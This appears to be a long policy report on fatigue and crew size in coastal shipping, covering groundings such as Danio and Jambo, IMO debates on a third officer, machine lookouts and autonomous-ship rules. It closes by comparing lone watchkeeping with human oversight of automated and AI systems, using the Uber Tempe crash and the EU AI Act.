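Danio measured 1,499 tons and traded near the coast. Its flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, let it sail with two officers. The UK would have done the same and required a third only for unlimited trading, so a lax flag state does not explain why Danio had two watchkeepers.

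The table specifies more officers for ocean voyages, where watches can run undisturbed for days, than for coastal ones, where port calls keep interrupting the officers' sleep. MAIB suggested that this difference dates from a time when two officers could reasonably cope on a coaster, because slower cargo handling kept it in port much longer and its crew did less of the cargo work. Port stays have since shortened, and inspections, audits and paperwork have increased.

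The table dates from Danio's time. The UK has since twice replaced the notice that contained it, most recently with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Merchant Shipping Notice 1868 Amendment 1*. The new notice incorporates the IMO's 2011 principles and still gives guidance on manning levels, so owners should use it rather than the table above to find today's minimum.

### The attempts to require three

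MAIB's 2004 study recommended that the UK ask IMO to review its manning guidelines so that every merchant ship over 500 tons would carry a master and two bridge watchkeeping officers. Under the proposal, flag states could exempt ships on limited local operations. The change would have ended the two-officer option in the UK's table for ships of 500 to 3,000 tons.

The UK took the subject to IMO together with other governments and the European Commission. The UK's *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships* (November 2006) asked IMO to describe a master and two other deck officers as "normal in all circumstances" on ships above 500 tons, and to urge states to think very carefully before accepting fewer. Besides MAIB's study, the paper cited a Swedish study of 32 collisions and groundings, 84% of which happened between 2300 and 0800.

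This request was weaker than MAIB's. A state could still have approved two officers after careful thought, and the resolution the UK wanted to amend was not binding. MAIB later wrote that the UK had proposed to the EU and IMO a mandatory requirement for coastal ships, so the UK may have asked for more elsewhere.

Unions and shipmasters supported the argument behind the proposal. *Fatigue with respect to Ships Manning Levels* (2006), from the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, described fatigue as "endemic" and inextricably linked to crew size. *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships* (2006), from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, also linked fatigue to crew size.

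Other submissions focused on how to set manning levels. The United States' *Manning Trends and Approach to the Review* (2006) called for a systematic approach, and Australia's *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships* (2006) suggested extra factors for states to consider and ways to support enforcement.

Shipowners wanted IMO to look first at whether states enforced the existing rules on rest. Two employers' bodies, ICS and ISF, made this case in *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships* (2006). Together with a third body, BIMCO, they represented over two-thirds of the world's merchant tonnage. They argued that fatigue has many causes, and that a ship with too few people should be identifiable because it would fail to comply with the rest limits. They acknowledged a suspicion that a few flag states were "competing" over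 the crews they would accept, but thought this was possible only because enforcement was weak.

The argument depends on honest rest records. Danio's officers altered theirs until the spreadsheet showed compliance, so the records did not suggest that the ship was short of people. In their paper, ICS and ISF acknowledged part of this problem, warning that inspectors might check only that a ship kept records and not whether the records showed enough rest. They asked whether IMO should require better supporting evidence.

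MAIB reports that the UK proposal failed for lack of international support, but does not name the states that withheld it. The papers show that discussion moved from how many officers to require to how crew sizes should be set. By 2010, according to ITF and IFSMA's *Comments on the report of the fifty-sixth session of the Sub-Committee* (2010), France and the UK were calling for an "auditable, verifiable and transparent procedure" for setting them. The resolution that IMO adopted the next year included a framework for doing so, but governments could still depart from it.

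After the Danio grounding, MAIB tried again with recommendation 2014/110, which asked the UK to work with the European Commission and EU states on a proposal to IMO that all ships in short sea trades carry at least two watchkeepers in addition to the master. Later that year, InterManager, ITF and The Nautical Institute's *Seafarer fatigue, minimum manning and the mitigation of fatigue* (2014) argued that a company that applies to run a ship with the master and chief officer on 6/6 watches, and a flag state that agrees, are in most cases both failing to meet their obligations. ITF is the international transport workers' union and InterManager represents ship management companies, so the criticism came from both sides of the industry.

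Recommendation 2014/110 does not appear to have led to any binding rule. In October 2024, Kairit was still carrying wheat from Germany to England with two watchkeepers.

### IMO's new review

IMO returned to the subject in 2025, when it decided to spend two years examining which legal instruments could help with "imbalances between workload and crewing levels" (IMO, *MSC 110th session*). The work began in February 2026. The Nautical Institute's *Fatigue Study commenced by IMO* (2026) mentions 18 formal accident reports among the evidence of a problem.

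So far the states have mainly agreed on how to study the problem. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* records that Indonesia and other states put forward a four-phase plan and that China listed gaps in the rules. Britain is coordinating a group that is reviewing the rules and the root causes of fatigue and will report in 2027. Some delegations wanted IMO to assess the scale of the problem before considering any change to the rules.

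The same meeting noted that port inspections have "significant limitations" as a check on rest hours and crew size, and that flag states and companies therefore have an important role. This weakens the shipowners' 2006 argument, at least where it relied on port inspectors. IMO also intends to coordinate with the International Labour Organization, because states may update the Maritime Labour Convention. A binding rule on a third officer is unlikely before the end of the decade and may never be adopted.

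### The trials of solo night watches

Hansard's *Ships safety*, the record of a 1987 parliamentary answer, mentions increased pressure from shipowners for a "single night look-out", which would mean fewer people on the bridge. The minister, David Mitchell, replied that the government intended to commission research on bridge lookouts at night.

In 1989 a Danish yard delivered the tanker Petrobulk Mars, with a bridge designed for one person. According to MarineLink's *B&W Product Tanker 'Petrobulk Mars' Is First Ship Ever To Be Equipped*, the ship's classification society, a private body that certifies ships, considered the bridge safe for a lone officer by day and night under normal conditions. The owner still had to wait for IMO to allow lone watches at night.

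IMO set the terms for trials of solo night watches in 1991. About thirty ships took part in the first trials, and the results suggested that a solo watch was as safe as the usual watch and no more likely to cause pollution. This account comes from AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC/Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*, a press release for Groke Technologies, a company that sells lookout equipment. In June 1996 IMO nevertheless called on flag states to stop the trials indefinitely.

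MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, from the mid-1990s, reports that the trials stopped under pressure from several member states and that IMO then let them continue until the end of 1997. The 1996 instruction may have caused this interruption or ended the extended trials early. Either way, IMO never added darkness to the conditions under which an officer may be the sole lookout.

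The objections were partly about the kind of ship that would use the permission, because a new tanker with a purpose-built bridge and a rested officer is a poor guide to a coaster like Danio. Maritime Magazine reports that Martin Dyer-Smith, a ship's officer turned industrial psychologist, sailed on several short-sea ships for the MCA and concluded that one-person bridges carried numerous risks.

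Thirty ships are also too few to show that solo watches are safe. Suppose such ships normally have one serious navigational accident every 50 ship-years, and that keeping the night watch alone doubles the rate. Thirty ships would then average 1.2 accidents a year, with a 30% chance of having none, so the trials could well have produced good results even if the practice was dangerous.

The Netherlands, Germany and ICS asked IMO in 2023 to allow trials again, and Liberia later supported one-person night watches in a separate paper. IMO told a sub-committee to consider the proposals in February 2025. The Dutch shipowners' association pointed to better detection equipment and argued that a sailor released from lookout duty could work by day, which would reduce stress on the crew. Danio's crew had released their lookout for day work without permission.

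### The case for a third officer

The grounding of Jambo, a 1,990-ton cargo ship, off the Summer Isles on 29 June 2003 shows how two officers can become exhausted while broadly following the rules. Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system* reports that the chief officer worked six hours on and six hours off at sea and supervised the cargo in port. His last chance of a full night's sleep had been four nights earlier. He fell asleep shortly after 0400, missed a turn, and the ship hit a reef at 0515. Rescuers took off all seven crew before it sank about four hours later with 3,300 tons of zinc concentrate.

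MAIB found that his work pattern generally followed the regulations on hours, but that the regulations did not protect him from the disruption of loading in port. Consultants from Qinetiq reached a similar view using a computer model built for aircrew. They thought that people might tolerate 6/6 for fairly long periods, but that port work inevitably caused high fatigue and that 6/6 gave them no chance to recover.

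With a third officer, one person can supervise the cargo while another sleeps. The master also has more time for duties outside the watch schedule. The UK pointed out in its 2006 paper that a master who acts as the ship's pilot has to be on the bridge in pilotage waters, whoever's watch it is. On a two-watch ship, the master loses sleep to do this.

A master who is always either on watch or asleep also has little chance to see how the other officer works. In one case, a chief officer alone on the bridge in snow failed to avoid a buoy. The MAIB found that, with only two watchkeepers on board, the master struggled to assess the chief officer's competence and relied on him too readily in dangerous waters.

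Supporters of a third officer do not think fatigue training could replace one. When the United States proposed such training at IMO, John Bainbridge of ITF said he did not object to it but feared that IMO would make a course mandatory "while we walk away from the real problem". The UK argued in its paper that training is of little use to a seafarer who is fast asleep.

### Alarms, lookouts and fatigue plans

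BBC Marmara is the best argument for relying on lookouts and alarms rather than a third watchkeeper. It had three watchkeepers working four hours on and eight off, and its second officer still fell asleep after drinking. A third watchkeeper doesn't protect against alcohol, illness or a bad night's sleep, whereas a watch alarm responds to an inactive officer whatever the cause. Ships already have to carry alarms and post lookouts at night. Enforcing those two rules would need no new treaty, and a ship like Danio, which had two qualified seamen, would need no extra crew.

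Enforcement has proved difficult, though, and an alarm works only once the officer has stopped responding. It doesn't make the officer any less tired when handling cargo, mooring the ship or making decisions.

Fatigue management aims to reduce tiredness directly, ship by ship. A company would estimate how sleepy its planned schedule would make each officer and change the plan if the estimate was too high. It could hold the ship in port overnight, hire someone ashore to supervise the cargo, or add an officer for a busy period. Qinetiq gave this kind of advice in the Jambo case, concluding that officers who alternate between night watches at sea and day work in port need time in port to recover from the nights.

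This approach allows for differences between ships, which a fixed number does not. Two officers on a ship that calls at a port every ten days may sleep better than three on one that calls every day. But it relies on accurate records, which Danio did not have, and on a company that will accept delays. A fixed number is easier to verify, because a state can count the officers.

### Cost, recruitment and competition

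Neither the UK nor the shipowners estimated the cost of a third officer in their 2006 papers. The UK wrote only that preventive costs "may often be minimal" compared with those of accidents. There seems to be no public estimate for coasters since then, so the best available approach is to work out how common accidents would have to be for the extra officer to be worth the cost.

Let *w* be the yearly cost of the extra officer, including cover during leave, *C* the average cost of a grounding, and *r* the share of such groundings that a third officer would prevent. The officer pays for the post through avoided groundings alone if the yearly chance of one is greater than

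*w* ÷ (*r* × *C*).

With invented figures of €80,000 for the officer, €4 million for a grounding and one-half for *r*, the threshold is 4% a year, or one grounding every 25 years per ship. Few coasters can be running aground that often. If an average grounding cost €20 million because some caused serious pollution, the threshold would fall to one every 125 years.

The owner will usually see a weaker case for another officer than the public does, because the owner pays all of the officer's wages but bears only part of the harm from an accident. Danio earned nothing for more than five months after it grounded, but insurance normally covers much of the repair bill, and a spill on the Farne Islands would have mainly harmed wildlife and the local tourist trade.

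Competition makes it hard for one owner or one state to act alone. If a single flag state required three officers, owners could register their ships elsewhere. An IMO rule would remove that problem, but coasters compete with lorries and would still lose some cargo if freight rates rose. For ships that now carry two deck officers, the rule would increase demand for officers by half. This could be a serious obstacle if qualified officers are scarce, although some might stay at sea longer if the work were less exhausting.

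Some exceptions seem reasonable. A ship that makes short crossings and ties up every night hardly needs three watchkeepers, and MAIB's 2004 recommendation made an exception for limited local operations. The dispute is about whether ordinary coastal trading between countries should be an exception too.

### Would the third officer's hours go to rest?

MAIB's recommendations specify how many officers a ship should carry but not what watch schedule they should keep. A master and two mates can share the watches, each spending four hours on watch and eight off. But the master can also stop keeping watches, leaving the two mates to alternate every six hours. Each mate would then spend as long on watch as Danio's chief officer did, though the master might take over some of their other work.

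Owners could also recover the cost of the extra officer by carrying one fewer seaman. On Danio, that would have left only one qualified lookout for the whole night. To give officers more sleep, a rule would need to require a three-watch schedule and prevent cuts to the rest of the crew. Otherwise, it could add an officer without adding much rest.

### Does a lookout keep the officer awake?

If company on the bridge keeps a tired officer awake, a lookout could provide much of the benefit that supporters expect from a third officer. Jambo's master required a lookout at night, but the seaman on duty left the bridge at 0355 to check the engine room and accommodation, with permission to smoke in the mess room on the way. The chief officer fell asleep 10 to 20 minutes later. Kairit's chief officer also fell asleep soon after sending his lookout on rounds.

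The two cases are suggestive, but both lookouts left late in a night watch, when an officer is likely to fall asleep anyway. Jambo's seaman had to make hourly rounds, so the chief officer had presumably been alone for short periods earlier that night without incident. The later hour may have mattered more than the lookout's absence. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving equally tired officers a lookout on some nights and none on others.

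Even if talking with a lookout keeps officers awake, a ship that relied on this would still have an exhausted officer in charge.

### Do ships with three watchkeepers run aground less often?

Officers on 4/8 watches sleep longer than those on 6/6 and report being somewhat less sleepy, but nobody appears to have compared how often their ships run aground. As with lone watches, accident reports cannot show which schedule has the higher rate of groundings without figures for how much time ships spend at sea under each.

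A proper comparison would need a lot of accidents. Suppose researchers followed two fleets of similar coasters for the same number of ship-years, one with two watchkeepers per ship and one with three, and the third watchkeeper halved the number of groundings caused by sleep. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 75 such groundings, some 50 in the first fleet and 25 in the second. MAIB counted 12 such groundings in the nine years after its study.

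Several countries would have to pool their investigations to reach that number. The researchers could get the hours at sea from AIS tracks, but they would need the actual crew lists to tell reliably which ships had three watchkeepers. A manning certificate gives only the minimum crew, and BBC Marmara sailed with four more people than its certificate required.

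## Can a machine keep the lookout?

As a cheaper alternative to another officer, equipment makers offer cameras and software that monitor the sea and alert somebody when a vessel comes too close. Such a system can advise an officer who stays on watch, allow the officer to leave the bridge for set periods and rest on call, or let somebody ashore keep the watch over a data link. An officer who has left the bridge to sleep can no longer look out of the window when the software is wrong.

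### From camera image to alert

A machine lookout combines sensors because each misses something. Radar works in fog and darkness but may get only a weak echo from a small wooden or plastic boat. AIS misses vessels without a transponder, and international rules require one only on passenger ships and on cargo ships above about 300 tons, as *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) points out.

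Cameras can help with the lookout, and infrared cameras work at night because they detect heat. Prasad, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking*, describe the usual steps. The software finds the horizon, separates possible objects from the water behind them, and follows each object from frame to frame while correcting for the camera's own movement. Waves make this harder than on land because the background moves too, and haze reduces contrast. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2016, but the moving background is still a problem.

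The software then classifies the object, since a cargo ship has different duties towards a boat that is fishing than towards another cargo ship. It also has to estimate the distance. A camera at height *h* above the water sees the waterline of a vessel at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, which gives

distance ≈ *h* ÷ *θ*,

with *θ* in radians and ignoring the Earth's curvature. The estimate depends on finding the vessel's bottom edge. This is one reason why the 2018 paper considers the standard score for object detection unsuitable at sea. That score divides the overlap between the software's box and the true box by the total area the two cover. Suppose a camera 20 metres up views a ship 40 metres high, and the software's box misses the bottom four metres. The box still scores 0.9 out of 1, but the ship appears 25% further away than it is.

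Finally, the system predicts how close the two vessels will pass. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²,

at a distance of |**r** + *t***v**|. A vessel four miles ahead and half a mile to one side, closing at 20 knots on a parallel track, will pass half a mile off in 12 minutes. If the limit is one mile, the system raises an alert.

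The prediction assumes that neither vessel turns. L'Ecume II changed course about two minutes before the ferry Commodore Goodwill hit it, so any earlier prediction would have been out of date. Scot Carrier turned towards the barge Karin Høj about six minutes before they collided, which left enough time for an alert to be useful.

### What have tests measured?

The test results cited here for complete lookout systems come from their makers and give little detail. According to Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, the manufacturer Anschütz tried its collision avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord and said that every function performed excellently. That summary gives no detection ranges and no rates of missed vessels or false alerts, so it might also fit a system that found every ferry but missed one kayak in five.

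Another company, Robosys, worked with the Australian Maritime College to compare its software's courses with those that people chose in a simulator. Participants had to guess which courses people had chosen. The company said the software's choices fell in the middle of the range, with people at the extremes. This suggests that other navigators would find the software's behaviour familiar, but resembling a human choice does not make a course safe.

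A useful trial would run the system on working ships for months and compare its detections with an independent record of what was around each ship. It would report how far away the system first detected small boats without transponders, separately for day, night, rain and fog. It would also need to report false alerts per hour, because a maker can get the system to miss fewer vessels by accepting more false alerts.

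Even perfect detection could prevent only some of the accidents. In most of the collisions in MAIB's 2004 study, the officer already knew the other ship was there. Equipment on Scot Carrier and Solong had also detected the vessels they hit, so a camera would have helped only if its alert had been harder to ignore. A system that wakes somebody when the ship leaves its planned route would do more than a camera to prevent groundings like Danio's.

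There is also no good evidence on how officers behave once they have a machine lookout. The nearest comparison is the Japanese master who dozed in front of a badly aimed motion sensor, partly because he trusted the watch alarm to wake him.

### An empty bridge with an officer on call

Kalevi Tervo, who develops autonomous ship technology at the engineering company ABB, told Laursen that an electronic lookout suits good weather on the open sea, when little changes and people get bored. Under agreed conditions, the crew could then leave the bridge unattended and rest. Tervo does not think machines can simply replace a person, because human lookouts also use their initiative. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant on the same research project, gave the example of a lookout who steps in when the officer is occupied with something else.

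The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that most of the recent ventures only assist the bridge team. A more ambitious one began in June 2026, when Polaris Shipping agreed with a shipbuilder, a software company and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, to study an unmanned bridge for a very large ore carrier. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage. The agreement covers a concept study, so it has produced no results from sea.

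Engine rooms on many ships already work in a similar way. The duty engineer sleeps in a cabin and gets up if an alarm sounds. But an engineer can often shut down a faulty machine, whereas a ship moving at 16 knots keeps approaching whatever set off the alert.

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation after a call from the officer on watch. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes for emergencies and 6.1 minutes for routine calls, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

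These times determine how far away the machine must detect a vessel:

range needed = closing speed × (takeover time + time to manoeuvre) ÷ 60,

in nautical miles, knots and minutes. The table assumes a ship at 16 knots and an invented six minutes to turn and get clear.

| Takeover time | Fishing boat approaching at 5 knots | Ship approaching at 16 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (about the emergency average) | 3.2 miles | 4.8 miles |
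| 6 minutes (about the routine average) | 4.2 miles | 6.4 miles |
| 10 minutes (slowest emergency answer) | 5.6 miles | 8.5 miles |

A large ship with AIS should be easy to detect at these distances. A fishing boat without a transponder is harder to detect, and the system would have to find it at three to six miles before anyone could safely leave the bridge. A ship that can steer clear by itself needs less detection range, but then the officer on call is no longer the main safeguard.

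In their most stressful calls, the masters took 3.1 minutes on average and recalled having 8.1 minutes before it was too late. That five-minute margin depended on an officer noticing the problem and deciding when to call. The masters rated the officer's handover as fully effective in 27 of 37 such calls. They rated the bridge's alarms and messages as fully effective in only 18, and as ineffective in 11. A master who came up to an empty bridge would have to rely on the alarms and displays alone.

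The respondents were volunteers recalling past events, and the averages combine masters who had been asleep with those already awake. An officer woken from deep sleep would probably be slower. Any company that plans to leave a bridge empty could first run a simple experiment, timing officers who are asleep when the alert sounds.

### The rules in late 2026

IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July on a voluntary basis. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships on which autonomous or remote technology supplements or replaces the crew's work. Extra automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. A system that only advises the officer therefore probably leaves the ship's legal obligations unchanged, including the need for a human lookout at night.

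For ships that go further, the company tells the flag state how the ship will operate and within what limits, assesses the risks and tests the systems. If the ship leaves those limits, it must enter a "fallback state", a condition planned in advance to keep it from doing harm. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, and must be on board if anybody else is.

The code requires a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which leaves open whether to compare the machine with the watch the law requires or the watch ships actually keep. A good machine lookout might easily outperform the officer on the Danio, who was alone and asleep, and still be worse than the rested officer and separate lookout that the law requires. A flag state that used actual practice as its standard would reward shipowners for breaking the lookout rules.

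The code is also unclear about officers on call. Crew who manage autonomous functions must "always be able and prepared to take over", with ample time to understand the situation. The flag state decides whether a sleeping officer is "prepared". In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of a late draft, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in defining autonomous functions as free of human intervention while requiring humans to oversee them.

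The navigation chapter requires ships to comply with the COLREGs but does not mention Rule 5. It calls for the navigation system to continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation. Whether sensors alone can satisfy Rule 5 is therefore still open. The rule places the duty on the vessel without specifying a person, which supports the view that they can. But it lists sight and hearing separately from other available means, which suggests that its drafters had human senses in mind. The case for compliance is stronger if an operator ashore watches and listens through cameras and microphones than if software works alone.

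Hearing is also a practical problem. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or voice radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). A fishing skipper who radioed such a ship to ask what it intended to do would get no useful answer unless a person was listening.

gCaptain reports that states have so far allowed autonomous ships through experimental approvals and individual arrangements. Japan has run trials with four vessels and two control centres ashore. In December 2026 the classification society ABS published requirements for certifying unmanned vessels (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*). A vessel certified by a classification society still needs the flag state's permission.

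IMO aims to gather experience first, then adopt a binding code by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026). Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

### Watching several ships from shore

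A remote operations centre is a control room from which people ashore monitor or steer ships. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation for such a centre, which Norwegian researchers developed over seven rounds of testing. It began as a single screen in a van and became a cockpit with a 225-degree display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback.

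The commercial attraction is that one crew can oversee several ships. Krogness describes in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* how the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime and its research partners expect this to work. Normally, operators see only the most important information about each ship. When one ship has a problem, the screens show full information about it, and if several have problems at once, another crew takes over some of them. The developers have not yet put this fully into practice. Marit, an electric cargo vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people aboard in July 2026 while it awaited final approval.

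Two ships may need help from the same operator at once. Suppose each ship needs attention for half an hour a day, at random times. When one ship needs help, the chance that the operator is already busy with another is about 4% for an operator with three ships and about 17% for one with ten. These invented figures are optimistic because ships' problems do not occur independently. Fog in a busy strait or a failed satellite link could affect several ships at the same moment, and the crew that takes over would need time to understand ships it had not been watching.

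The best experiment on such operators is by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They put 32 navigators and video gamers in a simulated control centre. Each participant passively monitored one or three ships for 5 or 30 minutes, then had to intervene twice. In one case the automation detected the danger and handed over control, and in the other the participant had to notice the danger. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without decision-support software.

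Participants performed worse with three ships, with less time and without the support software. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

The result on boredom gives only limited reassurance. Half an hour is about when Mackworth's volunteers began to miss more signals, and a real watch lasts many times longer. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, so they had reason to expect something to happen. If the design split them evenly, each comparison had 16 people on either side, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of boredom. The effect of supervising three ships was evidently large enough to detect despite these limits.

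Over months, operators may also get out of practice. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that one person will oversee several ships on long ocean passages and will seldom need to intervene, and so may lose skills and "ship sense". An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot test this.

### More rest, or fewer people?

Software does not get sleepy at 0400, and an unattended bridge could give officers whole nights in bed on an ocean passage. But the most tired officers are usually on coasters like Danio and Jambo, which spend very few hours in conditions that would allow an empty bridge. A large ore carrier on a long ocean passage spends many more hours in such conditions, but its officers have far fewer port calls to disturb their sleep.

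On a coaster, the machine would more likely replace the seaman on lookout than the officer, who would be as tired as before and now alone on the bridge.

Critics expect officers to silence the new alerts as they silenced those of ECDIS. Scot Carrier's crew had switched off this kind of warning, which supports the critics' view of systems that advise an officer on watch. The autonomous ship code is meant to prevent this. It calls for as few alerts as possible, ideally one for each situation. It also calls for the ship to keep its data for at least 30 days, so that an investigator or the flag state could see what an officer had ignored. Alerts could still fail to sound if crews set the limits too wide, as BBC Marmara's crew did on their chart system, probably by mistake.

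The fear of smaller crews is also well founded, because supporters advertise them as a benefit. Krogness lists lower costs among the benefits and reports that one uncrewed survey vessel needs 75% fewer people than the ship it replaces. Supporters answer that there are too few officers anyway. Two shipping bodies, BIMCO and ICS, estimated in 2021 that the industry would be about 89,000 officers short by 2026. Under the code, each flag state would still set crew sizes by the same non-binding principles that let coasters sail with two watchkeepers. Those principles don't guarantee that the crew would get the hours saved by a machine as rest.

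If the watch were moved ashore, operators could sleep at home, take breaks and work beside colleagues who would notice if one of them dozed off. Some would still have to work at night, however, and many of Project Horizon's officers fell asleep after midnight in simulators on land.

A shore watch can also fail when everyone is awake, as it did at Stornoway, where the coastguard was helping with a rescue while BBC Marmara headed for the rocks. A remote operator would have had more information and could have steered the ship, but might also have had to choose between two demands on their attention.

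Saudi Arabia proposed that the code cover the interaction between people and automation. IMO left the subject to the period of gathering experience, but had not yet drafted the framework for that period when it adopted the code. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports that a working group of the marine engineers' institute IMarEST has recommended pilot projects that look at operator fatigue. Such projects would answer the critics best if they covered full night shifts over several months, with rare, unannounced problems on more than one ship.

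## What does the record show about leaving one person to oversee an automated system?

The shipping industry has decades of experience with one person overseeing a machine that does most of the work, and companies that use AI now create similar jobs. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison between lone watchkeepers and people who oversee AI systems, so applying lessons from ships to AI is an inference that holds only as far as the two jobs are alike.

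### The argument from precedent

According to the argument, good automation leads to an unexpected accident through a predictable series of steps. The evidence from ships is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence from ships |
|---|---|
| The automation handles almost everything | Established for quiet passages |
| People stay on to deal with rare failures | Partly established, since officers also have routine turns to make |
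| Cost reduces the people watching to one | Suggested |
| A rule and a presence check stand in for the second person | Suggested |
| People evade the check, or satisfy it without paying attention | Established that it happens, but not how often |
| The failure arrives and nobody sees it in time | Established in individual accidents, but not as a rate |

Posting a lookout is clearly a burden on crews, but BBC Marmara had more people than its certificate required, and one officer still kept watch alone.

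The law requires both a watch alarm and a lookout at night, so the alarm has never formally replaced the lookout. Shipowners have come closest to an official substitution by requesting new trials of solo night watches, partly on the basis of better detection equipment.

The ship accidents also differ from failures of AI oversight in what went wrong. Danio's autopilot worked as intended, and the officer's job was to make the next correction on schedule. Someone overseeing an AI system more often has to notice that it has made a mistake, which is a different and possibly harder task.

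### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the argument more closely. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which like MAIB does not assign blame, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

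The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than the designers permitted. They had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

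The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

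Fatigue was not a factor. The operator had had the chance to sleep for seven hours, and she was about two and a half hours into her shift and had driven for about 45 minutes of it. Her case is closer to that of Scot Carrier's second officer, who was using video chat, than to that of Danio's exhausted chief officer. She could also respond to a clear prompt. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

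### From two operators to one

When this operator began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat ready to drive, and the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and it told NTSB that combining the jobs let it run more cars.

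Unlike the ship investigations, this case documents a decision to go from two people to one so that the same staff could cover more machines. The NTSB concluded that the decision gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted a hazard and served as a reminder to the operator of what the job was.

It is less clear that a second operator would have prevented this crash, because that person would have worked mainly on the laptop and the pedestrian was in view for only a few seconds. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors, but not the cut in the number of operators. The stronger argument for a second operator is that few people would watch television for half an hour next to a colleague. MAIB made a similar point about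 the tablet on Scot Carrier.

Uber replaced the second person with a ban on phones and a camera pointed at the operator. Managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and gave the other nine more training. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

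The Tempe crash is a single case, which NTSB investigated because somebody died. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. NTSB doesn't say how many of those cars had one operator or how far they had driven, so the crash rates with one and two operators are unknown, as they are for ships.

A machine might also have been a better backup than a second person. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled during self-driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it turned this braking back on, put two people in each car again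 and limited the speed to 25 mph.

NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. It cites one other example from shipping, the grounding of a passenger ship, and adds that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. In MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the chief inspector reaches nearly the same conclusion about ships' officers but does not extend it to AI.

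### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
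- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it;
- intervene or stop the system.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most of these systems, the Act does not specify how many people are needed or how long they may work without a break. Rule 5 of the COLREGs also does not specify how many people must keep a lookout.

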